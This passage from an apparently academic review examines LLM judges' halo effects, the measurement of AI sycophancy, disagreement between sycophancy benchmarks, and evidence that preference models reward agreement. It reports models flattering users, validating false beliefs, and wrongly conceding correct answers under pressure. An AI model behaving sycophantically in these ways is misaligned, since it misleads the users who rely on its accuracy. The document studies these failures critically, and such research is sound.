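The choice of models also raises the correlations. The setting that produced the .93 figure included both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters. A model that weak will lose to nearly every other model on nearly every criterion, much as the weakest summarization system did on SummEval. The .93 shows that the five criteria rank these models in nearly the same order, but it is weak evidence that the judges can't tell correctness from style in a particular answer.

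The low $R^2$ may also be due to the judges changing the weights from question to question. The prompt told them to do so, for example by deciding whether factual accuracy mattered more than style for each task. A regression with fixed weights counts such changes as unexplained variance. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that judge benchmarks often confuse errors in scoring with the way a judge combines its scores, and ignore whether the rubric determines a winner. If answer A is more correct and answer B has better style, the Arena-Hard rubric doesn't determine which should win. But if all five scores favor A by the same amount, changing the weights has no effect, so this explanation works only if the criteria did *not* collapse in single comparisons.

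Unreadable output probably contributed as well. Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a score from the judge's answer, which happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the setting. DeepSeek's failure rates were almost the same for all five criteria, which suggests that the scores usually failed together. Recording all five as ties makes the criteria look more closely related than they are. If the overall verdict is still readable, it also weakens the verdict's relation to the criteria. Some of DeepSeek's 90% unexplained variance may therefore come from formatting problems. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B failed in only about 1% to 5% of cases and still left more than half of the variance unexplained.

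Arena-Hard Auto finally converts the verdicts into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, counting strong preferences three times as much as weak ones. For these ratings, the $R^2$ rose to .998, and to 1.000 with squares and products. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ratings give a false appearance of stability. But averaging alone would produce much of this rise, as would the small number of models. The version with squares and products has 21 coefficients, and no setting had more than 12 models, so if the regression had one row per model in a setting, it would fit perfectly whatever the verdicts were. Like any average, the ratings obscure how noisy the single verdicts are, but a high $R^2$ doesn't show that the ratings rank the models wrongly.

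### Alpha, cross-loadings and HTMT

Feuer and colleagues also propose an index of "psychometric validity" with three parts. The first is Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of items ranks the things being measured. They treat each benchmark question as an item and compute alpha separately for each criterion:

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(X_j)}{\text{Var}\left(\sum_j X_j\right)}\right),$$

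where $X_j$ is the score on question $j$ and $n$ is the number of questions. If the questions have nothing in common, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. If they all rank the models similarly, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. For items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar r$, it equals $n\bar r/(1+(n-1)\bar r)$. With 500 questions, an average correlation of only .01 gives an alpha of .83. A high alpha on this benchmark may therefore be due more to the number of questions than to the judge.

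All four judges scored the same benchmark, so the spread of the material can't explain differences between their alphas. But Zhu points out that the judge with the higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate, because alpha counts a judge's repeated errors as real differences. In Zhu's data on short science answers, the judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, and the yes/no version of alpha was .522, compared with an average of .470 if errors had occurred independently at the same rates. On Arena-Hard Auto, a judge that marked down one model's formatting on every question could raise its alpha in the same way. Zhu's comparison with known correct verdicts isn't possible here, because nobody has them for a criterion like style.

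The second part of the index is the cross-loading ratio, a criterion's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other factor. Feuer and colleagues treat 1.5 as the midpoint between poor and good separation.

The third is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It compares correlations between two criteria with correlations within each of them:

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar r_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{ii}\,\bar r_{jj}}}.$$

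Suppose correctness scores on different questions correlate .20 on average, style scores correlate .25, and correctness scores correlate .19 with style scores. The ratio is then $.19/\sqrt{.20 \times .25} \approx .85$, a common cutoff above which researchers doubt that two constructs are distinct.

HTMT has the same form as Spearman's correction for unreliability and, like it, adjusts for random error but not for anything systematic that the scores share. When one judge supplies all the scores, a halo effect and a real correlation between the criteria both raise the ratio. HTMT can therefore show that the judge's scores for two criteria are hard to separate, but not which of these is the cause.

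The index averages alpha, a rescaled cross-loading ratio and one minus the average HTMT, so a high alpha can hide the problem the index is meant to detect. A judge with an alpha of .95, a cross-loading ratio of 1 and an HTMT of 1 would have indistinguishable criteria but still get an index of .41, more than three-quarters of it from alpha. Feuer and colleagues don't tabulate the three parts, so their evidence for factor collapse is mainly the rank correlations and the loadings.

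### Measuring halo in essay grades

To identify halo, a researcher has to remove the correlation that comes from the responses themselves. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried this with LLM judges that grade essays, and pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data. The study covered 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen and 2,377 essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection with two trained human raters per essay. The ENEM rubric has five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points, and every judge scored all five in one call, three times per essay.

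The raw scores for the five competencies correlated with one another at an average of .48 to .79, depending on the judge. The human scores for the same essays correlated at .64. Such correlations aren't evidence of halo by themselves. A student who reads a lot may have both better grammar and better arguments, so an accurate grader will give that student high scores for both.

Sunkavalli therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the quality of the essay and the habits of the rater. It models the odds that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ a score in category $k$ instead of the category just below it:

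$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the judge and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of the competency. The term $\rho_r$ adjusts for which of the three repetitions the score comes from, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching category $k$. If the right-hand side equals 1, the judge is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher of the two scores as the lower.

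The fitted model gives an expected score for every essay, judge and competency. The standardized residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts. Suppose an essay's expected score from a judge is 120 for both grammar and argument, with a standard deviation of 40, but the judge gives it 160 for both. Both residuals are then +1. If a judge's residuals often rise and fall together, something specific to that judge is affecting several scores at once. Sunkavalli correlated the residuals for each of the ten pairs of competencies and used the average correlation as the measure of halo.

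The most important term here is $\theta_n$, the overall quality of the essay. Subtracting the part of each score that reflects it removes the main reason, other than halo, for the competencies to correlate. A judge's severity can't create halo, since taking 30 points off every score leaves the correlations unchanged.

Residual halo averaged .26 across the 12 judges but varied a lot. The table shows five of the judges, along with the correlation between their total scores and the human totals.

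| Judge | Residual halo | Correlation with human total |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | .49 | .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .38 | .50 |
| Opus 4.6 | .22 | .56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .16 | .53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | .15 | .51 |

Nova 2 Lite and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human totals almost equally well, although Nova 2 Lite had more than three times as much residual halo. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement on the total score would miss this difference, but it would matter to a student deciding whether to work on grammar or argument.

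The method can both underestimate and overestimate halo. It estimates each essay's quality from the judges' scores, so if most judges overrate the same fluent essay, their shared error raises the estimate and largely disappears from the residuals. Residual halo therefore mostly captures how a judge's overall impression differs from the consensus, and would miss a bias toward fluency that all the judges share. The model also gives each essay only one underlying quality. If some essays are strong in two related competencies and weak in the others, the residuals for those two will correlate even if the judge scores them perfectly.

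### Why the comparison with human raters reversed

Sunkavalli predicted that LLM judges would show more halo than trained human raters, by more than .10. The ENEM essays had no suitable human baseline, so the human figures came from two ASAP essay sets with separate trait scores. Residual halo for the human raters was .00 to .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, with a pooled average of .148. The judges averaged .264, which is .116 higher and just above the predicted minimum difference of .10.

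But this comparison mixed two instruments. The judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the humans had scored English essays on different traits. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model per set to all the raters together. (Anthropic had withdrawn access to the twelfth judge, Sonnet 4.) The result reversed:

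| Essay set | Human raters, modeled alone | Human raters, modeled with the judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .00–.07 | .36 and .47 | .07–.36 (median .19) |
| Set 8 | .26 | .53 and .59 | .27–.58 (median .37) |

On set 7, no judge showed more halo than either human rater. On the other set, no judge showed more than the human rater with the stronger halo.

The human raters' halo rose sharply between the two analyses, from nearly zero to about .4 on set 7, even though the human ratings were the same. Sunkavalli concludes that residual halo depends strongly on the calibration, meaning the set of raters and scores used to fit the model, and that comparing values from studies with different calibrations is meaningless.

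A likely reason is that the consensus depends on which raters the model includes. When it includes only the two humans, the opinions they share become part of the essay's estimated quality, and their residuals are small. When it also includes 11 LLM judges, the estimate mostly follows the judges. If the humans like an essay more than the judges do, their residuals rise on all of its traits, which counts as halo. The human scores for the ENEM essays fit this pattern. In a model with 12 judges, their residual halo was .48, higher than that of every judge except Nova 2 Lite.

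If this explanation is right, the second comparison may be biased against the humans, just as the first may have been biased against the LLM judges. A fairer test would need as many human raters as LLM judges, or an estimate of essay quality from raters outside both groups. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved until someone runs a pre-registered comparison on one instrument. Sunkavalli ran the second analysis after a reviewer questioned the positive result, and acknowledges that a clear negative result might not have prompted the same check.

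The study shows that judges given the same essays and rubric differ widely in how much their subscores move together, after accounting for overall essay quality. It doesn't establish that LLM judges have more halo than trained people.

### One call or several

When a judge scores all the criteria in one call, the scores may agree because it produces each one with the earlier ones in its context. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models that filled in questionnaires. When a model chose a point on the scale early in a call, such as 4 for positive statements, it tended to reuse that number for similarly worded items from other subscales. Across 37 models, an average of 67% of the subscale pairs failed the .85 cutoff for HTMT. Those models were not grading responses, but a judge could repeat numbers in the same way, and its scores would then be correlated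 even if it had no general impression of the response.

One remedy for halo is to score each criterion in a separate call. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for LLM judges, does this partly to reduce halo. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges, which scored 125 ENEM essays on one competency at a time. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was not pre-registered.

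The improvement suggests that about half of the measured halo came from producing the scores together, but part of the improvement may be due to random error. The judges' outputs were partly random, and separate calls give each score its own independent error, which lowers correlations even if the judge's underlying impression stays the same. Repeating the separate calls and averaging the results would show how much of the improvement is noise.

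The remaining .16 could reflect real relations between the competencies. It could also be halo, because a judge that scores only grammar still has the whole essay in its context. A judge may also fail to apply the one criterion it is given, as the reversed medical criteria showed. In a second test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used pairs of medical responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored each response on that criterion alone and changed its verdict as intended in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another small model wrote the responses, so some pairs may have been faulty, but only a very large number of faulty pairs would explain this result.

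Feuer and colleagues also compared joint and separate scoring for correctness, conciseness and style. The models' ratings changed greatly, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the failures they found are not artifacts of scoring all the criteria at once.

This doesn't contradict the essay results, because Feuer and colleagues looked at how whole models ranked, while Sunkavalli looked at how scores for the same essay vary together. Scoring each criterion separately could halve the halo in individual answers and still leave GPT-4 above OPT-125M on every criterion. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is better overall, but it's weak evidence that a low style score for one answer reflects that answer's style.

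Less halo also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two ways of scoring on nine sets of human-labeled responses with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), making 27 comparisons. The accuracies were equivalent to within 5 points in 16 comparisons, and the result was inconclusive in seven. The other four showed a significant difference, two in favor of each method.

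After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences in the main analysis remained significant. Both were on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, and both favored scoring the whole rubric at once. Luna matched the human score exactly 14% of the time when it scored one criterion at a time and 20% of the time when it scored the whole rubric. Gemini's exact matches rose from 30% to 36%. When the researchers pooled the other eight sets, they found no significant difference for any of the three judges. Separate scoring also cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

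The gains on ELLIPSE may have more to do with severity than with halo. Both judges gave much lower scores than the human raters but were somewhat less harsh when they scored the whole rubric. Luna's average shortfall shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% for syntax but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion.

Accuracy against human labels is an imperfect test of whether a judge scores criteria separately, because the labels may contain halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine sets, human ratings of correctness correlate .94 with those of overall helpfulness. Some of that correlation is surely real, since wrong answers are rarely helpful. But if the human raters let a general impression affect both scores, a judge that does the same will match their labels better than one that keeps the two criteria separate.

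## Is sycophancy itself one thing?

To show that a helpfulness score doesn't simply track sycophancy, a researcher needs a separate, valid measure of sycophancy. Such a measure is difficult to develop because researchers use the word for several behaviors. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, mention agreeing with a user's false claim, praising the user too much and withholding corrections. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that researchers don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. If all these behaviors rise and fall together, one score may be enough. Otherwise, two studies of "sycophancy" may be measuring different behaviors.

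### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied how people perceive sycophancy. Using earlier research and dictionary definitions, they wrote 30 statements about a chatbot's behavior, covering nine proposed dimensions: agreement, disagreement, uncritical evaluation, deference to authority, hedging, inauthenticity, obsequiousness, over-affiliation and excitement. They recruited 877 online participants in three samples. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated from 1 to 5 how well the statements described the chatbot.

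The first study used conversations about stress. Rehani and colleagues kept statements that loaded above .60 on one factor and no higher than .30 on any other. They dropped the statements about authenticity because these caused estimation problems and related inconsistently to the other statements. The final scale therefore doesn't cover insincerity, although several of the dictionary definitions mention it.

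For the second study, they used conversations with a chatbot that had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. They reduced the scale to eight statements in three groups:

- *Uncritical agreement*: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, didn't disagree and didn't question the user's assumptions.
- *Obsequiousness*: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to win the user's favor.
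- *Excitement*: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

The third study tested this structure on new participants and conversations. The three-factor model had a comparative fit index of .94 and a root mean square error of approximation of .11, slightly above the researchers' cutoff of .10. Most of the misfit came from the statements about disagreeing and questioning assumptions, which are similar in meaning. Allowing for this similarity improved the indices to .97 and .08. A one-factor model fit significantly worse, a comparison the SummEval analysis lacked. Correlations between the factors ranged from .27 to .62 in the second study and from .44 to .58 in the third, lower than the .86 between coherence and relevance.

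Rehani and colleagues also found evidence for a general factor. They used hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variance in the total score comes from one factor that all the statements share. It was .70 in the second study and .61 in the third. They conclude that the three facets are distinct but share an underlying construct.

The general factor is less certain than these figures suggest. Suppose the three facets load on it with strengths $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$. Their correlations should then be

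$$\phi_{12}=\gamma_1\gamma_2,\qquad \phi_{13}=\gamma_1\gamma_3,\qquad \phi_{23}=\gamma_2\gamma_3.$$

These three equations have three unknowns, so they can be solved for almost any three positive correlations. With only three facets, the model's fit can't show whether a general factor exists.

The design of the conversations also raised the correlations. An instruction to agree and flatter increases agreement and obsequiousness together, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. For two groups of equal size,

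$$\text{cov}_{\text{total}} = \text{cov}_{\text{within}} + \frac{\Delta_1 \Delta_2}{4},$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between the two chatbots' average scores on the two facets. In the second study these differences were 1.76 and 1.65, so the last term is about .73. The total covariance, from the published correlation of .61 and the standard deviations, is about .89. The instructions therefore account for roughly 80% of it, and among people who read the same kind of chatbot, agreement and obsequiousness would correlate only about .22. The same calculation for the third study gives .27. Much of what looks like a general tendency to be sycophantic may come from the researchers' having switched both behaviors on at once.

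### Overlap with warmth

Rehani and colleagues present the scale's ability to separate the two chatbots as discriminant validity. The difference was large in the second study, where the average scores were 4.09 and 2.70, but a measure of warmth might have separated the chatbots too. The participants' other ratings of the same chatbots are more relevant evidence. The table gives the correlations in the second and third studies.

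| Perceived quality | Total score | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .32, .24 | .34, .34 | .09, −.06 | .45, .45 |
| Agreeableness | .47, .26 | .48, .32 | .29, .04 | .35, .36 |
| Trust | −.08, −.11 | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |

Excitement correlates .45 with empathy but only .26 to .37 with the other two facets of sycophancy. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, a facet of sycophancy should correlate more with the other facets than with empathy, so excitement may belong with warmth instead. Rehani and colleagues suspect that excitement is the facet least necessary for people to perceive sycophancy.

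Obsequiousness is much easier to separate from empathy, and people trusted obsequious chatbots less. The total score's correlation with trust is close to zero because obsequiousness is negatively correlated with trust and excitement is positively correlated with it. An enthusiastic chatbot that people trust could therefore get the same total as a fawning one that they don't.

Uncritical agreement is harder to interpret. Agreeing with someone is sycophantic if they are wrong, but may be reasonable if they are right. Rehani and colleagues designed the scale for conversations with no correct answer, so it can't distinguish these cases. A kind, perceptive reply to someone who has done nothing wrong would score high on agreement and probably on excitement.

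Some of the overlap may be halo, since each participant rated everything about one chatbot. But making a model warmer can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to give warmer responses. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were more likely to validate users' false beliefs, particularly when the users expressed sadness. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes instructions for rewriting responses to be more caring while preserving every factual detail, so the rewriting wasn't meant to teach the models to make more errors. Better rating instructions can't remove a correlation of this kind, because the models themselves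 become both warmer and more sycophantic.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows how tone alone can raise a sycophancy score. The study examined replies to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and asked whether they were in the wrong. Three of its four sycophancy indicators came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark whose LLM judges check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, hedges its advice or accepts the user's framing. The fourth was positivity. The researchers also measured receptiveness, which is language that signals a willingness to engage with someone else's view, even if the writer disagrees with it.

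Sycophancy and receptiveness correlated .64 among replies that told the user they were in the wrong. Part of this correlation is true by definition, since validation and positivity count toward both measures. The researchers then told a language model to rewrite human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially.

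Isley and colleagues measured deference separately by describing the same conflict twice, once from the user's perspective and once in the third person. Their score is .50 if the change has no overall effect on the model's judgment, and higher if the model tends to blame the user less when the user tells the story. Asking Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised the score from .47 to .56. When Claude wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, the score was .48. Tone and deference can therefore be separated, but simply asking for more receptive replies changed both.

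### Human and LLM raters

Rehani and colleagues also had three LLMs rate all 838 conversations in the collection they had sampled for the second and third studies. The methods section lists the models as GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general discussion repeats that list but later names GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so it is uncertain which models produced the ratings. The table therefore gives only the model families for Claude and Gemini, with average scores for the sycophantic and challenging chatbots.

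| Raters | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Study 2 | 4.46 vs. 2.70 | 3.82 vs. 2.17 | 3.93 vs. 3.51 |
| People, Study 3 | 4.20 vs. 3.01 | 3.64 vs. 2.37 | 4.01 vs. 3.61 |
| GPT-4 | 4.81 vs. 2.26 | 4.98 vs. 2.89 | 4.92 vs. 2.76 |
| Claude | 4.87 vs. 2.42 | 4.72 vs. 2.27 | 4.53 vs. 2.32 |
| Gemini | 4.85 vs. 2.61 | 4.76 vs. 2.79 | 4.83 vs. 2.98 |

Every LLM scored the two chatbots far apart on every facet, and Rehani and colleagues conclude that LLMs can do what human raters do. But the LLMs may have recognized one chatbot as sycophantic and the other as critical, and then scored all three facets accordingly. Rehani and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, though the averages support it. People saw a large difference between the chatbots in agreement and obsequiousness but thought both were fairly excited. Their gap on excitement was 24%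 of their gap on agreement in the second study and 34% in the third, compared with 83% to 90% for the LLMs.

This is only an inference, because the people and the LLMs rated different samples of conversations. People read 16 conversations in each study, which may have been unusually similar in excitement. The LLMs also received example descriptions for each point on the scale, which could have widened the gaps. Or the LLMs' ratings may have been accurate, and the flattering chatbot was far more enthusiastic. A researcher could test these explanations by having people and LLMs rate the same conversations, then comparing the correlations among facets separately for each kind of chatbot.

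People don't always separate criteria better than LLMs. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had an LLM judge score Gemini models' responses for sycophancy and for whether they refused the user's request. On 73 responses that people also rated, the two criteria correlated .71 in the human scores and .07 in the judge's. The human scores are weak evidence because they came from five people, including Keough and three family members. The 73 responses also weren't typical, because Keough had favored ones on which the judge's repeated votes disagreed. Across all 8,830 responses, the judge's correlation was .36, and three other judges had correlations of .23 to .41 on a sample of 1,200. LLM judges separated the two criteria reasonably consistently, but the study can't show whether ordinary people would combine them.

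### Length as a confound

Keough's audit also found that longer responses tended to get higher sycophancy scores. The rank correlation was only .18 across the sample of 1,200, but it was .55 when users claimed authority to support a false statement and .51 when they asked for help with something unethical. It was −.16 when users demanded praise, because the most sycophantic replies there were short and effusive.

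Keough points out that judges may score longer responses higher because of their length, or that longer responses may really contain more flattery. The negative correlation makes it unlikely that a simple length bias fully explains the results. Another possibility is that a model can refuse an unethical request in two sentences but needs several paragraphs to comply. Length would then indicate compliance for that kind of prompt and mean little for other kinds.

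Length can make two scores correlate even if they have nothing else in common. If a helpfulness score correlates .50 with length and a sycophancy score correlates .55 with it, the two will correlate about $.50 \times .55 \approx .28$ from length alone. To test whether a helpfulness score rewards sycophancy, a researcher would have to compare responses of similar length.

### Agreement and praise inside models

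Ratings can show which behaviors occur together, but not whether a model could produce one without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could, using arithmetic problems and simple factual questions the model could already answer correctly. They called agreement with a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, sycophantic agreement, and agreement with a correct claim genuine agreement. They also varied whether the response contained exaggerated praise, such as calling the user brilliant, independently of whether the claim was correct.

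A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. For each behavior, the researchers averaged the activations for examples with the behavior and subtracted the average for examples without it:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about .99. This fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below .2 with both in every layer.

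Vennemeyer and colleagues then added these directions to the activations while the model was writing. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but barely changed how often it praised the user. Adding the direction for praise made it praise the user more, with little effect on how often it accepted false claims. They found similar results in two smaller models. So a developer who stops a model from accepting false claims may not reduce its flattery.

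This is consistent with the correlation of .49 to .61 between uncritical agreement and obsequiousness in the human ratings. A model can have separate mechanisms for agreement and praise and still use them together in most conversations, especially if its instructions call for both. All exaggerated praise counted as sycophantic in the experiment, so it doesn't show that models distinguish deserved praise from flattery.

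Praise may have more in common with emotional validation than with factual agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, holds that praise and social sycophancy reflect the same tendency to flatter and affirm users, openly in praise and implicitly in validation or hedging. This is compatible with the earlier result, because sycophancy could include one tendency to affirm people and another to accept their false claims.

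A single sycophancy score can hide this difference. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) started with neutral responses and had a language model make each one more sycophantic in three successive steps, and less sycophantic in another three. An LLM judge's sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of .89 with the resulting seven levels. Measures of style, such as politeness, hedging and sentiment, shifted only modestly across the levels, and length didn't rise or fall steadily, so the judge probably wasn't reacting to surface style alone. But its scores can't show whether the more sycophantic responses praised the user more, agreed with the user more, or both.

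### Do sycophancy benchmarks agree?

If agreement, praise and validation are partly separate, benchmarks that target different ones may give different results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore uses three benchmarks. One tests whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, another tests whether it repeats users' opinions, and the third, ELEPHANT, tests whether it protects users' self-image.

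Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, compared several benchmarks with their own judge, case by case. SycEval challenges a model's answer and records sycophancy whenever the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. SYCON Bench records whether a model changes sides during a conversation. The FIGS judge reads the whole exchange and considers whether the model had a good reason to change its position. All the responses came from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The published counts give the following correlations between yes/no verdicts:

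| Verdicts compared | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval graded by GPT-4o and by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 400 | .39 |
| SycEval graded by GPT-4o, and the FIGS judge | 400 | .40 |
| SycEval graded by Gemini, and the FIGS judge | 400 | .34 |
| SYCON Bench and the FIGS judge | 55 | .14 |

Regrading the same answers with a different SycEval grader changed the verdicts about as much as switching to the FIGS judge. GPT-4o marked 93 exchanges as sycophantic and Gemini marked 40. Unreliable grading could therefore explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Definitions matter too. Pulipaka and colleagues read the 20 exchanges that Gemini had marked as sycophantic but their own judge had not. In nine, the model had corrected a real mistake. In the other 11, it had kept a correct position and Gemini had misgraded the reply.

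The correlation of .14 for SYCON Bench comes from an unusually hard test. In all 55 scenarios, the user presents valid new evidence, so a model may be right to change its position, but SYCON Bench counts that change as a flip. The two measures might agree more often on ordinary conversations.

For ELEPHANT, the researchers had Luna answer 50 requests for advice or support in several styles. ELEPHANT's validation judge flagged 100% of the replies that flattered the user and endorsed their view, 94% of the warm replies that gave the correct advice, and 8% of the cold replies that reached the same conclusion. The judge was detecting warmth, much as Isley and colleagues' results would suggest.

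Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions designed to minimize ELEPHANT's scores that called for no sympathy, no hedging and frequent challenges to the user's assumptions. Of 200 replies written this way, the validation judge flagged 2.5%. The FIGS judge failed 56.5% of them on a separate scale for acknowledging what the user had shared, including a reply to someone who had just found a relative's affectionate emails after his sudden death. The same researchers built FIGS as an alternative to these benchmarks, so its judge isn't a neutral standard. Still, training a model to lower its ELEPHANT scores could easily make it colder without improving its advice.

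## When the preference signal rewards agreement

One explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and models learn this preference from people's choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea. They first showed that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after a user asked whether it was sure. They then examined the human choices that developers had used to train preference models (another name for reward models).

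### Which features predicted people's choices

The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a collection of human choices released by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 24 features, one at a time. It judged, for example, which response was more truthful, which was friendlier and which agreed better with beliefs the user had stated. Each comparison became a number $\phi_i$: +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were similar. A logistic regression then predicted which response people had chosen:

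$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of named features. If the coefficient $\alpha_i$ is 0.24, a response with more of feature $i$ than the other response has a 56% chance of being preferred when the two are equal on all other features.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although being authoritative ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. People's choices favored truthfulness as well as agreement with the user.

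### Correlated and missing features

A regression on observed features is a useful test of discriminant validity because it estimates the effect of agreement while holding other measured features, such as friendliness, constant. Like a reward model, it can't easily separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. In an ordinary regression on two features with correlation $r$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, which is 5.3 times when $r$ is .9.

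Sharma and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. They used separate features for agreeing with beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user only implied. The two estimated effects had a correlation of −.3, which means a higher estimate for one could be partly offset by a lower estimate for the other. They therefore reported a combined effect. Other pairs of features had weaker correlations, and the results were similar when they refitted the model six times, leaving out a sixth of the data each time. Overlap among the features on their list doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

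A feature missing from the list is harder to deal with. If the regression omits a feature with a true coefficient $\alpha_2$, the estimate for agreement becomes approximately

$$\tilde\alpha_1 \approx \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 d,$$

where $d$ is the average increase in the omitted feature when agreement rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The list included friendliness and empathy but not praise. Suppose people care about praise, with a coefficient of .40, and don't care about agreement at all. If $d$ is .6, the regression will give agreement a coefficient of about .24. That is the 6-point effect again, in a world where agreement has no influence.

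Sharma and colleagues left out their features one at a time and refitted the model to see how much an omission could matter. Individual effects changed, but the overall pattern held. A missing feature of similar strength is therefore less likely to explain the result, but one more strongly connected to both agreement and choice still could.

Part of the measured effect may come from following ordinary requests, because GPT-4 labeled responses for agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs." Someone who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference, and a response without meat agrees with it better. GPT-4's general impression of a response could also have affected several of its labels. Sharma and colleagues checked some labels by hand and got qualitatively similar results with Claude 2 as the labeler, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

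The regression shows that matching the user predicts human choices even after accounting for two dozen plausible alternatives. To show that agreement causes the choice, however, a researcher would have to rewrite responses so that only agreement changes. The regression and the preference model have similar accuracies, but this doesn't establish what the preference model rewards, since two models can be right equally often for different reasons.

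### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The model then scored responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected the user. It scored the sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for misconceptions at the hardest of eight difficulty levels, the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

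These percentages don't estimate how often the model would prefer sycophancy in ordinary use. The brief corrections gave no details, so some of the 95% may reflect a preference for fuller answers. The researchers also used a related preference model to pick each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 drafts, and they describe doing this only for the sycophantic responses. They acknowledge that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true. The test shows that a sycophantic response can score higher than a correction if it is written persuasively enough.

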